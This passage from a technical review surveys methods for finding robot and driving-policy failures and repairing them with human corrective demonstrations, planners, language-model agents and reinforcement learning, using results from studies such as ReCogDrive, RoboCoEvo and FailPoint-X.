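| Random | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.691 | 0.691 |

Allocating data by failure rate improved the final result by about three points even with a frozen map, and updating the map added nearly three more. The gain from updating is less certain because the two maps performed almost identically up to 80,000 steps, and the advantage appears only in the last measurement. The updated map's score of 0.751 has a 95% interval of 0.715 to 0.787, which includes the frozen map's 0.723 but not the 0.691 of equal or random allocation. That interval reflects only the choice of test scenes, and training the same model again could produce a different gap.

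Splitting training into rounds did not help by itself. With equal shares, training on all the data in a single stage reached 0.695, while training over several rounds reached 0.691.

### Caution, forgetting and bad scenes

Removing the paired controls from ReCogDrive's training data raised its collision-free rate from 0.751 to 0.944, but the model achieved this by braking indiscriminately. On streets without a pedestrian, its planned progress fell from 67% of the expert's to 22%. A mug policy could similarly avoid knocking mugs over by hardly moving, which is one of several ways to pass a search without becoming more robust. Luo and colleagues' limit on unnecessary braking might not have caught the problem, which was much easier to see in the loss of progress. They reject a model if it brakes unnecessarily at more than 10% of control moments on the development set, and this one did so at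 5% on the sealed set.

Their appendix reports what happens with different shares of ordinary driving data:

| Ordinary data (ρ) | Collision-free rate | Increase in error on ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.796 | 41.3% |
| 50% | 0.767 | 4.3% |
| 67% | 0.744 | 4.6% |
| 80% | 0.751 | 5.4% |

Without ordinary data, the model forgot much of its original task. Using ordinary data for half of the training set prevented most of this forgetting. Larger shares did not help further here, though the best ratio may differ for other models and tasks.

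Two other safeguards mattered. Luo and colleagues normally keep a new version of the model only if it beats the current one on the development set. When they accepted every version, the fourth round lowered the collision-free rate from 0.751 to 0.701. They also discard scenes that don't render as intended, for example because the pedestrian becomes visible too early or is too small to recognize. Training without these checks raised the collision-free rate to 0.804, but the gain again came from general caution, since the model responded to the pedestrian less often (9.5% of scenes instead of 16.5%) and made less progress on empty streets.

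### From planned paths to actual driving

The results so far come from open-loop tests, in which the model plans a path at fixed moments along the expert's route but never drives. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the model's plan, and the model plans again from wherever the car ends up. Open-loop retraining more than doubled AutoVLA's collision-free rate in the open-loop test, but in 163 closed-loop scenes its collision rate rose from 35.6% to 74.9%, and its rate of safe passage fell from 59.5% to 22.7%.

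Luo and colleagues then trained AutoVLA in closed loop. They let it drive in the simulator, recorded the situations it got into, and had the expert supply the right plan from each one. After two rounds, collisions had fallen to 12.3% and safe passages had risen to 78.5%. ReCogDrive improved at both stages, with safe passages rising from 15.3% to 42.9% and then to 85.9%. AutoVLA's reversal shows that a policy can improve on every failure state in a fixed set and still drive worse, because its own actions lead it into states that the set doesn't contain.

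Luo and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive on a full-size van, with a dummy pulled across its path on a closed track. The original model passed safely in one of five trials, the open-loop version in four and the closed-loop version in two. These samples are so small that if the original and open-loop versions were equally good, their five successes would be split at least this unevenly about 21% of the time. The open-loop version was also slower when the dummy appeared, typically moving at 2.87 m/s compared with 3.98 m/s for the original, which supports the improvement. The closed-loop version had done best in simulation, and Luo and colleagues suggest that it did worse on the van because its training emphasized the first point of each planned path over the rest.

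### Keeping earlier policies

A repeated search can also make a policy forget the conditions from earlier rounds. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, deal with this by keeping every policy. A language model writes both the environments and the policies as Python programs, for mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving. After each round, they run all the policies in all the environments and record the success rates m(i, j) of policy i in environment j. They then choose the probabilities w(i) that solve

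max over w of [ min over j of Σ w(i) m(i, j) ]

At the start of each episode, the system picks one policy according to these probabilities. For the two gripper approaches above, the solution is to use each half the time, which raises the worst case from 30% to 60%. The language model then proposes several changes to the latest environment, and the system keeps the version in which the mixture does worst.

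In the reported run, the newest policy did worse in earlier environments, while the weighted mixture kept up its performance in all of them. On a driving map not used in training, the weighted mixture scored 0.71, the newest policy 0.62 and an equal mixture of all policies 0.13. The equal mixture's low score shows that keeping old policies helps only if the weak ones are rarely used. On three unfamiliar maze tasks, the newest policy and the weighted mixture both scored 1.00, but these mazes were simpler than the ones in training. The averages come from only two runs.

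Sygkounas and colleagues use a min-max adversary, so they need a separate way to exclude impossible environments, and they restrict the language model to helper functions that ensure feasibility. When they tried to generate policies for the hardest environments without the intermediate ones, they consistently failed. None of their tasks involves manipulation, and storing dozens of short programs is much easier than storing dozens of VLAs.

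### Changing the software around the model

*RoboACE* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies the alternating scheme to manipulation without training any weights. A language model plans the task and calls either programmed skills or a VLA, π₀.₅. The system revises the prompts, skills, tools and stored notes around these models. In one phase, it revises the procedure that chooses practice tasks, using a record of what the robot can and can't yet do. In the other, it revises the software that carries out the tasks.

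The practice tasks stay fixed during the second phase, so every revision is tested on the same tasks. Before a newly constructed task enters the set, automatic checks confirm that the scene is physically valid, the objects are within reach, and the instruction matches the goal. These checks do not guarantee that the task can be completed.

All practice took place on LIBERO. Zhao, Yue and colleagues then tested the system on 200 other LIBERO conditions and on 200 conditions from each of three variants:

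| System | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ alone | 96.9% | 92.0% | 60.5% | 11.5% |
| RoboACE before revision | 63.5% | 64.5% | 59.0% | 19.5% |
| RoboACE after revision | 99.0% | 94.5% | 74.0% | 30.5% |

On LIBERO, the revisions raised success by 35.5 points, but most of that gain made up for the initial software, which performed far worse than π₀.₅ alone. The gains over π₀.₅ of 13.5 points on LIBERO-PRO and 19 points on LIBERO-X are more informative because neither variant was used during development.

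The results come from a single development run and compare the system's first and last versions, so they don't show how much the changing curriculum contributed. A system that revised its software on a fixed set of practice tasks might have gained as much. π₀.₅ itself never changed, so engineers who use the VLA without the surrounding software get none of the improvement.

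## Corrective demonstrations by people at failure states

AutoVLA crashed more often after open-loop retraining because its own driving took it into situations that its training data didn't contain. Manipulation policies trained on demonstrations have the same weakness. For example, a policy reaching for a mug might stop a centimetre to the left of where the demonstrators always stopped. No recording shows what to do from there, so the next movement is partly a guess and may take the gripper further off course. Engineers call this compounding error. Corrective demonstrations add the missing data by having a person show the policy what to do from such states.

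Ordinary datasets contain few examples of robots recovering from mistakes. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used set of robot recordings, and found that the robot backed out of a mistake to an earlier state in only 3.68% of the episodes.

### How errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give two limits on how much worse a learned policy can do than its demonstrator. For a policy that imitates demonstrations only, they cite an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell:

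C(π) ≤ C(π_E) + T²ε

For a policy trained with their own method, DAgger, which collects examples in the states that the learned policy visits, the limit is:

C(π) ≤ C(π_E) + uTε_N + O(1)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the learned policy and π_E is the demonstrator.
- T is the number of steps in a rollout.
- C is the expected total cost of a rollout. Each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the robot does something wrong.
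- ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, measured in states from the demonstrator's own rollouts.
- ε_N is the corresponding error rate in the states that the learned policies visit over N rounds of training, for the single policy that fits all those states best.
- u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.
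- O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with T.

For a rollout of 200 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limit for plain imitation is 200² × 0.001 = 40 extra wrong steps. If the demonstrator can always repair a mistake within 5 steps, and ε_N is also 0.001, the main term of the limit for DAgger is 5 × 200 × 0.001 = 1 extra wrong step.

The 40 is a worst case. A policy that errs with probability 0.001 per step, and gets every step wrong after its first error, would average about 19 wrong steps per rollout. About 82% of its rollouts would still have no errors, so all the wrong steps would come from the other 18%.

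DAgger's advantage depends on u, which is small if the robot nudges a mug but can be as large as T if it knocks a glass off the table, because no demonstrator can repair the damage. When u equals T, the limit returns to 40. ε_N may also exceed ε, because the policy has to learn the right action in a wider variety of states, but in this example the advantage would disappear only if ε_N reached 0.04. The guarantee assumes unlimited data in each round, a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT, and a convexity condition that neural networks don't meet. Robot studies typically run two to ten rounds, so they rely on the reasoning behind the bound, not on the guarantee.

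### Labelling, takeover and reset

In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the current policy controls the robot while an expert labels each state the robot reaches with the correct action. DAgger then adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process.

People find it difficult to label every state with the correct action, though a computer program can do it. The robot doesn't respond to the person's commands while the policy is in control, so the person can't feel whether a movement was too large or too late. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this is likely to worsen the labels and can make the robot less safe. In their method, the person watches and takes full control when the policy gets into trouble. The method outperformed both DAgger and plain imitation on a simulated and a real driving task, but mistakes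 the person doesn't notice get no labels.

Both methods require the person to wait for a failure. When a search has already found failure states in a simulator, engineers can load them and the person can start correcting at once. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *FailPoint-X* with failures of π₀.₅ on ten groups of simulated tasks. They restored each failure and had one operator finish the task from ten different moments around its onset. Annotation took 5.4 hours and active control took 14.0 hours. The operator succeeded in 88.8% of attempts, and they trained the policy on 2,320 of the recoveries, from 232 failures.

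Li and colleagues then tested the policy from failure states kept out of training. On 240 of these, at the three easier difficulty levels, it recovered 29.4 percentage points more often than a copy that had continued training on ordinary demonstrations for the same number of updates. Extra training alone therefore can't explain the gain. But the corrected policy also showed severe forgetting, and it succeeded 30.0 points less often than the original model from ordinary starting positions.

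The failures came from ordinary rollouts with different random seeds, not from an adversarial search. The training and test failures came from the same task configurations, so the result shows recovery in new attempts at familiar tasks but doesn't show that the policy could recover under a new type of perturbation.

### One round of corrections

Most studies with physical robots use some form of takeover. The policy runs with fixed weights for a whole round, and a person usually decides when to step in. *VR-DAgger* (2026) instead uses the policy's uncertainty to decide when to request help. This saves the person from watching constantly, but the policy can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low.

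Handing over control can make the robot jump if the person's hand is in a different position from the robot's. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) shows the operator both positions and blends the two sets of hand commands over two seconds. Hu and colleagues avoid having to align the positions by sending the robot only the changes in the controller's position after the operator presses a button.

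The system records the correction and who controlled the robot in each frame. The policy then trains on the corrections and earlier data. In *π\*₀.₆*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) restart each round of training from the original pre-trained model because they found this helped avoid drift over several rounds.

Later rounds of correction reach failures that earlier rounds could not. On box folding and jacket hanging, *Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports average task progress of 6.82% before any corrections, 50.68% after one round and 79.77% after two. After each round, the policy got further into the task and made new mistakes for the operator to correct.

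*DeMaVLA* (2026) recommends using the frequency of takeovers to judge whether more rounds are needed. In *Recova* (2026), takeovers fell from seven of eight episodes to none of seven over four rounds. However, a low takeover rate only covers the conditions in which the robot ran. If the operator never puts out a thick-handled mug, a low rate may suggest that no more rounds are needed even if the robot would fail with that mug.

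### Where the correction begins

In the mug example, the gripper closes too early and pushes the mug away. The starting point determines which lesson the policy gets:

| Correction starts | What the person shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the beginning of the task | The whole task, with the right grasp | How to recover from a mistake |
| Just before the fingers close | Moving further round the handle before closing | How to fetch a mug that has moved |
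| Just after the mug moves | Following the mug and grasping it again | How to avoid pushing it |
| After the mug has fallen off the table | Nothing useful | A task that is still possible |

Operators tend to start correcting late because they have to see the problem before they can react. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, the system stores the last five seconds of robot positions. The operator picks one and the robot moves back to it, so the correction can begin before the error has grown. This restores the robot's position but can't put back an object that has rolled away.

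A simulator can restore the objects too, but researchers must still choose which moment to restore. Li and colleagues have an annotator mark the earliest frame at which the failure might have begun and a frame by which it has certainly happened. They then choose ten frames at random from this interval, so some corrections may start early enough to avoid the mistake, while others start after it. The annotator doesn't have to judge exactly when the failure began, but one person did all the annotation, so it is unknown how closely another annotator would have agreed.

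A person can also record two demonstrations for the same failure. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, give the example of a robot that drops an object while carrying it. Picking the object up again teaches recovery, but it is more important for the robot to learn to carry the object without dropping it. After a large mistake, their operator finishes the correction, then puts the objects back in their original positions and demonstrates the whole task, which they call a counterfactual demonstration. If the robot was only stuck or slightly misaligned, the operator skips this second demonstration because the correction already shows the intended movement.

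### What to do with the actions that led to the error

A recording of a corrected rollout contains the mistake as well as the correction, so a policy that imitates all of it may learn, for example, to push a mug away and then fetch it.

The simplest remedy is to discard what the policy did before the person took over. Hu and colleagues keep only the frames that the person controlled, along with rollouts that the policy finished without help. *RePO-VLA* (2026) tests a version that stores the correction as a separate episode. For policies that output several actions at once, this prevents a training example from beginning with the error and ending with the correction. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a winning entry in a clothes-folding competition, gradually reduces the weight of the five seconds before each takeover to zero.

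Discarding these actions also removes evidence about what causes failures. Amin and colleagues' method, RECAP, keeps the whole episode and labels its actions. It trains a second model, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If an action's result improves on the value function's prediction by more than a set threshold, RECAP labels the action "positive". Otherwise, it labels the action "negative". The policy receives this label as an extra input during training. During deployment, engineers set the label to "positive" so that the policy produces the kind of action associated with good outcomes.

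On box assembly, each of two rounds of RECAP used 600 autonomous trials and 360 trials with human takeovers. Boxes completed per hour dropped at first, then reached twice the original level after the second round. The policy folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the ten-minute limit. The states where people took over came from ordinary practice on the task. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the autonomous trials.

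Amin and colleagues always label human corrections "positive", which is sensible only if people correct well. They acknowledge that taking over disrupts the robot and that even experts vary in quality, and they don't expect corrections to improve details such as speed. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, keeps the same rule in its RECAP baseline. *BEE* (2026) instead learns how consistent people are along each dimension of movement, and gives the policy more freedom to depart from their corrections where they vary more. Its success rate averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement-learning methods, but those comparisons don't isolate the treatment of corrections.

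RECAP's labels can also be wrong because the value function scores the same rollouts it was trained on. *SimPT* (2026) changes how the labels are computed to reduce this overfitting. On a real cable-insertion task, the revised method succeeded in 24 of 25 trials and standard RECAP in 18. Both used the same 1,672 training rollouts, 802 of which included takeovers. The revised method solved every case that standard RECAP solved, plus six more. If the two were equally good, all six differences would favour the same method only about 3% of the time.

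Studies disagree about whether the policy's own actions belong in the training data at all:

- In *Pixel-UMI*, training on complete rollouts gave 79.77% task progress after two rounds, compared with 69.77% for the human interventions alone. Complete rollouts also contain many steps that the policy performed correctly, which may explain the gain.
- Ankile and colleagues found that adding the policy's own successes to the imitation data lowered performance, although Hu and colleagues include them. They train the policy only on human actions and use the robot's successes and failures to train a value function, which chooses among the actions that the policy proposes.
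- Li and colleagues compared plain imitation of recoveries with a value-based method that also used failed rollouts. The difference was 1.5 points, too small to establish a benefit.

### Returning to a familiar state first

After the gripper pushes the mug away, the operator could grasp the mug from the gripper's current position, or lift the gripper back to its usual starting position and approach again. Hu and colleagues require every intervention to return the robot to a familiar state, which they call recovery, and then complete the current step, which they call correction. A coloured overlay on the camera image shows the operator where the grippers spent most of their time in the original demonstrations.

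They reason that returning to a good starting position is easier to learn than finishing the task. Many hand positions above a mug are good starting points, but only a narrow range of movements ends in a secure grasp. A policy that can return can try more than once. If each grasp succeeds half the time and the policy returns successfully after 80% of its failures, the overall success rate is 50% with one attempt, 70% with two and 78% with three.

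That calculation assumes each attempt has the same chance of success. A failure condition found by search may violate this assumption, because the thick handle is still there on the next attempt. If the policy always closes its gripper too early on that handle, returning for another attempt only lets it repeat the mistake, so the operator also has to show the right grasp.

When Hu and colleagues dropped the requirement to return in a simulated assembly task, operators mostly kept trying to complete it. Their data contained three to ten times as many frames of completion as of return. With the requirement, the ratio stayed between one and two. Hu and colleagues also end each episode as soon as the correction is over. Otherwise, the robot would begin the next step from a state that the person had helped create and that the policy might not reach alone. In simulation, performance improved faster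 with this rule.

On a real shirt-hanging task, the researchers' policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. They estimate that an earlier system used about 89 hours to reach 75% on a similar task, but the robots and models differed. The comparison on their own robot is more reliable. There, the method needed at most half as much data as training on full demonstrations, and it outperformed their implementation of HG-DAgger. All the failures came from ordinary rollouts with varied starting positions. The researchers used a specialized model and left tests on VLAs to future work.

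### States from deployment and from a search

In ordinary deployment, an operator sees each kind of failure about as often as it occurs in use. If one mug in a hundred has a thick handle, a thousand attempts will include about ten such mugs. The original mug policy would fail on about eight of them and on about 50 normal mugs, so most corrections would go to the more common failures and few to thick handles. A search can produce many more thick-handled failures, but it may also fill the dataset with conditions that almost never occur.

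This difference matters because the DAgger bound averages over the conditions in which the policy ran while people supplied the labels. The bound applies to deployment if those were deployment conditions, but if a search chose them, it applies to the search's selection and gives little information about the policy's performance on ordinary mugs.

Ankile and colleagues come closest to combining human corrections with a search on a physical robot. One of their policies succeeded 86% of the time, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the possible starting positions. Fifty episodes started in that quarter would therefore include about 27 failures, compared with about seven if they were spread evenly over all positions. Their method runs the policy without help, records where it fails, and begins some of the next round's episodes from those exact positions. The remaining episodes start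 as far as possible from every position already tried.

The evaluation covered three real tasks in 2,550 blinded episodes, with starting positions not used in training. The method improved final success by 10 to 34 points over HG-DAgger. That gain includes the benefit of the value function, but choosing starting positions by search also beat sampling them evenly with the same collection budget. The search varied only the objects' positions, so it could not reveal a weakness to new shapes, lighting or wording.

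Amin and colleagues selected more narrowly, having the robot practise only from one T-shirt position in which its policy often failed to fold the shirt correctly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time without any human corrections. Because people had chosen the position and the test reused it, the result shows that the robot overcame a known failure, but not that it became more robust in general.

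Concentrating on hard cases can waste effort if the robot rarely meets them. *Learning to Fold* collected corrections mainly from the hardest starting positions, although the competition assumed that garments would begin flat. The paper suggests that practising clean folds from easy positions would probably have earned a higher score.

People can also set up failures by hand. *EgoRecovery* (2026) starts its recovery tests from prepared situations, such as a table with some rubbish left after sweeping. Hu and colleagues object that invented failures may differ from the ones a policy actually produces. A search that runs the policy avoids this problem, though the failures it stores go out of date after retraining.

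The number of corrections per failure also matters. *OopsieRecover* (2026) notes that ordinary correction methods generalize only with enough examples in similar states, and tries to reduce this need by having people describe their corrections in words. A policy may therefore learn less than expected from a search that returns 200 unrelated failures if each gets only one correction. Li and colleagues collect ten corrections per failure, which gives the policy more examples around each mistake but covers only a tenth as many failures in the same operator time.

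## Recovery demonstrations made without a human operator

The operator in *FailPoint-X* spent about 19 hours marking and correcting 232 failures. An adversarial search can return thousands, so several groups use software to produce the corrections. The software attempts recovery many times and keeps the attempts that pass a check. If it can't recover from a failure, that failure never enters the training data, however often the search finds it.

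### Planners that know the whole scene

A simulator stores the exact position of every object. A motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm, can use these positions to work out a recovery without interpreting any camera images. Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, did this for three simulated tasks: picking up, pushing and stacking a cube. Their planner normally completes a task by moving the arm through a series of poses, A → B → C → D. They create and correct failures as follows:

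1. They shift or rotate one pose, so that the arm goes to B′ instead of B, or they freeze the arm for a while. If the task then fails, they keep the case.
2. They pair a pose from the failed movement with a randomly chosen pose from the correct one. The difference between the two is a candidate correction.
3. They run the task again, moving the arm to the wrong pose, then to the corrected pose, then through the remaining steps. If the task succeeds, they store the correction with the camera images.

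Lin and colleagues generated about 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections without any human demonstrations. They created the failures by randomly disturbing a planner's path, so these may differ from the mistakes of a trained policy. They also used the data to train a separate model that monitors the robot and suggests corrections. This model raised the success of three VLAs by up to 22.6% on average, but the VLAs themselves were not retrained. A method called CARE comes closer to repairing the policy itself. According to *RoboCoEvo*, it fits a statistical distribution to the states in failed rollouts, samples new failure states from it, and uses a motion planner to generate the corrections.

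The *FailSafe* data is unevenly distributed. For picking up a cube, it contains 10,575 corrections of errors along one horizontal axis, 189 corrections of wrong rotations and none of wrong heights. The counts don't show whether the rotation and height disturbances seldom made the task fail or their corrections seldom passed the final check.

A planner can also produce demonstrations that a policy can't imitate. It may reach for a handle on the far side of a mug because it has the handle's position. If the handle is hidden from the camera, the policy's input doesn't indicate when that movement is right.

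### Adapting recorded demonstrations

*MimicGen* (2023) starts from a few human demonstrations and cuts each one into segments that concern a single object. When the object is somewhere else, the program moves the whole segment so that the gripper follows the same path relative to the object:

T′_gripper = T′_object · T_object⁻¹ · T_gripper

Each matrix T gives a position and orientation, and the primes mark the new scene. If a mug has moved 10 cm to the right and turned 30 degrees, the recorded approach moves and turns with it. The robot then replays the joined segments in a simulator. *DynaMimicGen* (2025) extends the method to tasks in which objects move. It starts from one or two demonstrations and discards failed attempts until it has 1,000 successes for each variant of a task.

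*IntervenGen* (2024) applies the same approach to human corrections, adapting a few of them to new scenes and new failure states. This saves the operator from repeating the same recovery, but *RoboCoEvo* points out that a person still has to demonstrate each new kind of recovery. Adaptation also works better when objects are moved than when they are altered. For example, a path that closes the gripper correctly around a thin mug handle may collide with a thick one.

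### Programs written by a language-model agent

*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent to produce recovery demonstrations. The agent replays a failed rollout in the simulator, describes what went wrong, and plans a recovery from 16 ready-made skills, such as changing the gripper's width, approaching from another direction or grasping again. Conventional robotics software converts the plan into arm movements. If the attempt fails the simulator's success check, the agent receives a diagnosis and tries again, up to a fixed limit. The VLA is then trained again on its original data plus the successful runs.

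The tests covered three VLAs and four tasks, such as picking up an object or placing it in another. Liao and colleagues selected scenes that the training data covered poorly, and the models succeeded in 92 of 1,200. After the repair, they succeeded in 683 of 1,200 new scenes. On a physical arm, π₀.₅ failed in all 80 trials before the repair and succeeded in 46 of 80 afterwards, although every recovery in its training data came from simulation.

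The comparison on the physical arm is more reliable because both versions were tested on the same 80 scenes. But neither test includes a model trained on an equal amount of ordinary demonstrations. A version of π₀.₅ that never succeeds may not have learned to work with this robot and these scenes at all, in which case almost any successful demonstrations would have helped.

People wrote the skills and the success checks in advance but did not demonstrate individual recoveries. Liao and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,108 original failures the agent repaired. They blame most of the remaining failures on the models' architecture or training, citing problems such as unexplained jitter. Some may have remained because the agent never produced a recovery for them.

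### One program for many similar failures

*RoboCoEvo* instead groups failures into failure modes, in which the robot gets stuck at the same step in the same way. In a task about putting away decorations, for example, it stalls in front of closed drawers with both hands full. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy runs 50 or 200 times per task. A language-model agent, GPT-6 Astra, studies a sample of the failures, groups them into modes and writes a detector program for each mode.
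2. The detectors look through all failed rollouts for two kinds of starting state. In a corrective state, the failure has just appeared. In a preventive state, slightly earlier, the robot can still avoid it.
3. The agent writes a recovery program for each mode and tests it on states that it did not use while writing. The system accepts the program if it succeeds in at least 70% of them.
4. The agent changes the positions of the robot and objects in each saved state while preserving the failure mode. The program runs from the original and altered states, and the system keeps the runs that complete the step at which the policy had failed.
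5. The policy trains on the original demonstrations and the recoveries from all rounds, in equal shares. It then runs without the agent.

Two rounds raised success on all three benchmarks, which are all simulated:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Test trials | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K, long household tasks | 6 | 240 | 23% | 29% | 34% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, two-armed tabletop tasks | 50 | 2,500 | 79% | 90% | 93% |
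| RoboCasa, kitchen tasks | 10 | 500 | 79% | 88% | 91% |

The policies also learned to recover from failures. On RoboTwin, retraining raised the policy's recovery rate from 18% to 54% on the failures that the first round targeted. These rates come from the agent's own detectors, but the benchmarks' success checks confirm the overall improvement.

The recovery programs went out of date quickly. The first-round detectors correctly identified at least 94% of the original policies' failures, but only 54 to 72% of the retrained policies' failures. After the agent revised the detectors, that figure rose to at least 93%.

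*RoboCoEvo* tested the parts of the method separately on one BEHAVIOR-1K task, picking up trash. Each version added about nine to ten hours of data, and the Q-score is the average share of the task's goals that the robot had met by the end of a trial:

| Added training data | Successes in 40 trials | Q-score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary successful demonstrations | 14 | 0.64 |
| Recoveries with a separate program for each failure | 8 | 0.27 |
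| The same, with altered failure states | 15 | 0.48 |
| Recoveries with one program per failure mode | 20 | 0.76 |
| The same, with altered failure states | 23 | 0.84 |

Retraining on recoveries from separate programs made the policy much worse, although each recovery had passed the success check. *RoboCoEvo* attributes this to inconsistency between the recoveries, which a check on individual recoveries can't detect. The robot can put its hand in the same place with many combinations of arm, trunk and base positions, and agents working separately chose different combinations in similar situations.

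Altering the saved states also reduced computing time. The full method found enough failures in 50 rollouts and used 36 GPU hours to produce its data. Without altered states, it needed 499 rollouts and 147 GPU hours.

### A digital twin with people in reserve

In *Recova*, a coding agent uses camera images and recorded robot movements to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real workstation. It adjusts the objects' positions and contact properties until a replayed movement matches the real images. The agent then attempts the task in the twin. When an attempt fails, the agent names a correction, such as "push the stuck ring down", writes a program for it and records successful runs. It developed 25 recovery skills for four tasks this way.

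A separate recovery policy learns from the recorded recoveries. On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the task policy and calls the recovery policy when something goes wrong. After the correction, the same model compares the scene with images from the start of the attempt to determine whether the task can resume. If the recovery policy has no suitable skill or fails within 50 seconds, an operator demonstrates the correction. Both policies then train on the new data.

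*Recova* tested the result on packing a pencil box, stacking rings, and drawing and discarding mahjong tiles, with 20 trials per task. The original task policy succeeded in 19 of 80 trials. After training on its own successes and human demonstrations from deployment, it succeeded in 62, so human work contributed to the largest gain. With the recovery policy switched on, the system succeeded in 70. The recovery policy was a second policy running beside the task policy, so the eight additional successes don't show that the task policy had learned to recover.

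People also still took part in data collection. One operator can supervise four robots, and in a 14-minute session with that many, the task policy completed 22 of 31 episodes and people controlled the robots for 11% of the robots' time.

In the restoration check, the model judges from images, so it can approve a ring that only looks straight, and the recovery policy would then learn from a failed correction. A simulator's check avoids this weakness. The operator, however, can demonstrate recoveries that the agent has never managed, provided that the monitoring model notices the failure.

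### Learning from successful retries

A policy can sometimes produce its own recovery. After a failure, *FAR* leaves the objects where they are, returns the arm to its starting pose and lets the policy try again. Between attempts, it changes the policy slightly:

1. A value function finds the short action sequences after which its estimate of the robot's progress fell most.
2. The policy proposes alternatives for the same moments. A second learned function scores them, and FAR keeps the best ones that differ moderately from the failed actions.
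3. Ten training updates make the alternatives more likely and the failed actions less likely. This takes about 1.5 to 3 seconds.
4. Small random changes to the robot's movements help it try something new.

If a retry succeeds, FAR adds the whole recovery to the data for later training. It gives more weight to actions that the learned functions score highly, because even a successful attempt may contain useless movements.

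In simulation, each result below averages three training runs with 50 trials per task:

| Tasks | One attempt | Up to five attempts without learning | Up to five attempts with FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ManiSkill and RoboSuite tasks | 47.0% | 59.1% | 63.4% |
| Three RoboMimic tasks | 52.2% | 64.9% | 70.9% |

Most of the improvement came from having more attempts. Learning between attempts added 4.3 points in the first group and 6.0 in the second. On three real tasks, with 20 trials each and up to three attempts per trial, FAR's success rate was 11.7 points higher than the original policy's. These figures measure how well the robot retries, not whether it needs fewer retries after retraining. In separate tests of repeated retraining, *FAR* reports higher success than ordinary practice for the same number of scene resets. Every policy was a small model trained for one task, so the results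 may not carry over to VLAs.

On a subset of the simulated tasks, learning only what to avoid was worse than not learning at all. Retries without learning reached 68.3%. Suppressing the failed actions without promoting alternatives lowered this to 61.3%, while suppressing them and promoting alternatives raised it to 74.9%.

The method needs no operator to demonstrate recoveries, but it needs a signal that an attempt has succeeded, and the policy must be able to succeed occasionally. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, five attempts produce at least one success 67% of the time, compared with 5% of the time if each has a 1% chance. *FAR* likewise found that additional attempts helped less and less, and that the policy's initial ability limited the final result.

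### Reinforcement learning from failure states

In a simulator, engineers can load a failure state and let a policy practise from there by trial and error, so it doesn't have to repeat the original mistake before each attempt. They can reward the policy for finishing the task or for reaching any state from which the ordinary controller can finish it. *RecoveryChaining* (2025) takes the second approach, which requires a shorter sequence of correct actions. Its results transferred from simulation to a real robot, according to *Recova*.

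Engineers can train a separate policy to recover from failures, run it from many failure states and use its successful runs as demonstrations for the policy they want to repair. Some recovery policies learn only a small adjustment to add to an existing policy's actions, a method called residual reinforcement learning. A recovery policy may find movements that nobody thought to program, but it may also exploit errors in the simulator's physics, and the simulator's success check would count those runs as successes.

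If no attempt from a failure state succeeds, engineers can start attempts from an earlier, easier moment and move the starting point towards the failure as the policy improves. They can also supply a few synthetic demonstrations to produce the first successes, as *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) does.

### The bias toward solvable failures

All these methods favour failures that their generator, the software that produces the recoveries, can already solve. Let a(s) be the share of recovery attempts that start from failure s, and g(s) the generator's success rate there. If the system keeps only successes, the share of the training data that comes from s is

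k(s) = a(s)g(s) / Σ a(s′)g(s′)

where the sum runs over all failures. In an invented example, a search finds three kinds of failure with a mug, and the generator makes 1,000 attempts to recover:

| Failure | Attempts | Generator's success rate | Recoveries kept | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug pushed aside | 500 | 90% | 450 | 83% |
| Mug on its side | 300 | 30% | 90 | 17% |
| Mug wedged against a wall | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

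More attempts would correct the second failure's low share but would not help with the third failure. *VLAMotor*'s skill library, for instance, has no skill for pushing an object, so its agent might never free the mug, even though a person easily could.

The check keeps impossible cases out of the training data, but it also excludes solvable cases that are too hard for the generator, and it can't distinguish the two.

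In the first round of *RoboCoEvo*, the recovery programs detected and solved 85% of the failure states on BEHAVIOR-1K, 94% on RoboTwin and 67% on RoboCasa, leaving the rest without a recovery. After the policies had improved and the agent had revised its programs, the shares were 78%, 83% and 71%. The drops on BEHAVIOR-1K and RoboTwin would be expected if retraining removes the easy failures first. The 70% acceptance rule can also exclude whole failure modes, because a program that works 60% of the time contributes no demonstrations, even though its successful runs are valid recoveries.

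Other failures are missing because the policy doesn't get far enough to encounter them. In a meat-canning task, the original policy left the jar in the cabinet in 51% of trials. After two rounds, this fell to 3%, and the robot opened the lid in 79% of trials, up from 24%. Fetching the sausage then became the main obstacle, and the policy still never completed the task.

An improvement on the targeted failures can hide this bias. On RoboTwin, the share of test trials that failed in a targeted mode dropped from 18.8% to 6.0% in the first round, while the share that failed for other reasons rose from 2.1% to 4.0%. To see what the training data leaves out, engineers need to list the failures that have no recovery demonstration and test the repaired policy on those too.

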